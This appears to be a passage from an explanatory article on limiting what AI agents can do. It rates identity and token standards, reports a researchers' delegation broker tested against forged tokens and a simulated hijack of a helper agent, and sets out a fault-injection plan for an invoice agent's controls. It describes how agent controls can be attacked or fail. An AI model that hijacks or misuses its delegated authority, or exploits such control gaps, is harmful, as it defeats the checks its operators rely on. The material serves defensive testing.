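| Decide outside the model | Partly | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

OpenID Connect establishes who a person is, and OAuth 2.1 and Token Exchange issue tokens to programs that act for that person. SPIFFE gives each running program its own identity. Mutual TLS and DPoP prevent anyone but a token's proper holder from using it. Macaroons and Biscuit are tokens whose permissions a holder can restrict further but not broaden.

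If the ratings are right, a company that combined SPIFFE with Biscuit would meet six of the eight requirements. It would still have to build much of the other two, quick withdrawal of access and a complete log, itself. Dantuluri and Sundi add that no standard yet specifies how to combine such parts each time one agent delegates to another.

The ratings deserve some caution because they are the researchers' own reading of each standard, and their two tables disagree about MCP on three points. One table gives MCP partial support for replacing keys and for withdrawals, and none for logging, while the other reverses these ratings. The evidence on the frameworks is also uneven, since Dantuluri and Sundi attacked LangGraph, using a script in place of the model, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit supports the LangGraph result.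 Actual MCP installations may be worse than the specification suggests. In a survey cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication.

They then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token at each delegation. It withstood all 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The researchers also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over a helper agent. With an ordinary shared credential, the helper could take all 8,100 available actions. With the broker, it could take an average of 1.5. That average mainly reflects how small the researchers made the helpers' tasks. More usefully, it does not grow when the company adds tools.

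A stolen token worked when the thief could also present the victim's identity, as the researchers expected. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker, nor have they tested it with a live model or inside any of the frameworks they examined. An agent can still misuse any authority its task includes. If the broker's rules let a helper pay any listed supplier, an attacker who controls the helper can have it pay the wrong one.

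Dantuluri and Sundi assume that the broker and its supporting services work correctly, which is the most important limitation for fail-safe design. One of their 11 attacks used a token with a malformed condition, and the broker refused it. None of the attacks removed the list of revoked tokens, stopped the broker or filled its log.

### Breaking the controls on purpose

Fault injection fills that gap. Engineers deliberately break one part of a system and record what the rest of it does. For an agent, the result that matters most is what it could still do while the control was broken. A company could test its invoice agent in five steps:

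1. Build a copy of the system with an imitation bank, so that no real money can move.
2. Write a fixed set of requests, some of which the software should permit and some of which it should refuse. Run them while everything works, to confirm that it does.
3. Break one control and send the same requests from a script.
4. Record which payments reached the imitation bank, what reasons the software gave and how long it took to alert a person.
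5. Repair the control. Check that each delayed payment goes out once, if it is still authorised, and that the log has no gaps.

A script is better than a model for testing whether the software blocks forbidden payments, because a cautious model may decline to attempt one, as often happened in Uchibeke's contest. The test would then fail to reveal software that allows such payments. Testers should count payments at the bank rather than rely on the agent's messages, since Khan found that work could finish after a framework had confirmed its cancellation.

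Testing permitted requests matters as much as testing forbidden ones, because software that refused everything would pass every refusal test but be unusable. The test set should therefore include an ordinary payment, a harmless lookup and each emergency action.

The invoice agent depends on four lists: the agent registry, the supplier allowlist, the fraud denylist and the revocation list. Testers can delete, corrupt, delay or roll back each one, which gives 16 tests. They can also stop the policy decision point and fill the log, which brings the total to 18. The table gives an example of each kind of fault, with two further tests for payments already under way.

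| Fault | Requests | Correct result | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent registry and every stored copy | A registered agent and an unregistered one each send a payment | Both payments wait, and the operators receive an alert | Either payment reaches the bank |
| Cut the fraud denylist in half | Pay an account from the missing half | The software rejects the file, keeps its last verified copy and refuses the payment | The payment reaches the bank |
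| Hold back every new revocation list | Keep paying with a credential that the company has just withdrawn | Payments stop within the time limit that the company set for old lists | A payment goes out after that limit |
| Replace the supplier list with last month's and restart the software | Pay a supplier that the company removed last week | The software discards the old list and reports a rollback | The payment reaches the bank |
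| Stop the policy decision point | Pay an approved supplier, then cancel a different payment that is still pending | The new payment waits, with "no decision" as the reason, and the cancellation works | The new payment goes out, or the cancellation fails |
| Fill the log | Pay an approved supplier, then read a public price list | The payment waits and the agent can read the list | The payment goes out with no log entry |
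| Discard the bank's reply after it accepts a payment | Send the same payment again | The bank returns the reference of the first payment | The supplier receives the money twice |
| Withdraw an approval while its payment is in the queue | Release the queue | The software refuses the payment | The payment reaches the bank |

During the revocation list test, the software will probably allow some forbidden payments before the time limit, because an old list doesn't include permissions withdrawn after it was issued. Testers should record how many, since the company accepted this loss when it let the software use old lists. The rollback test includes a restart to check that the software keeps its record of the newest list it has received.

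The lost-reply test comes from a way of handling access requests described in Biometric Update's article on verified users. If the system has saved a request but its reply never arrives, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original tracking number and creates nothing new. A payment service can work the same way, provided each payment has its own identifier.

Some faults appear only when two events happen at nearly the same moment, such as a withdrawal and the release of a queue. A single successful test says little about these. If a forbidden payment gets through in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent attempts is

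1 − 0.99ⁿ

which passes 95% at n = 299. Testers should therefore repeat the queue test about 300 times and vary the timing. The other tests in the table need fewer repetitions, because a program that reads half a denylist will usually treat it the same way every time.

Controls can also fail together. An attacker who fills the log may do so to hide what happens after the denylist disappears. The 18 basic tests form

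18 × 17 / 2 = 153

pairs. A few of them make no sense, such as deleting a file and corrupting it too, but a script can run the rest overnight. The pairs most worth testing are those that combine a broken list with a broken log or a broken alarm, since a forbidden payment could then go out without anybody noticing.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the checking software, the format of a list or the rules. The tests should cover emergency controls, such as the kind of killswitch that set off Cloudflare's December 2025 outage. The company should also add a test for each real incident, much as the NIST, NSA and CISA practices recommend replaying an incident before restarting.

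A copy never matches the live system exactly. Its lists may be shorter, its clocks more accurate and its credentials different. Once the copy passes, the company can repeat a few tests on a small group of live agents at a quiet hour. It can limit those agents to £1 payments between its own accounts and keep an engineer ready to restore the lists.
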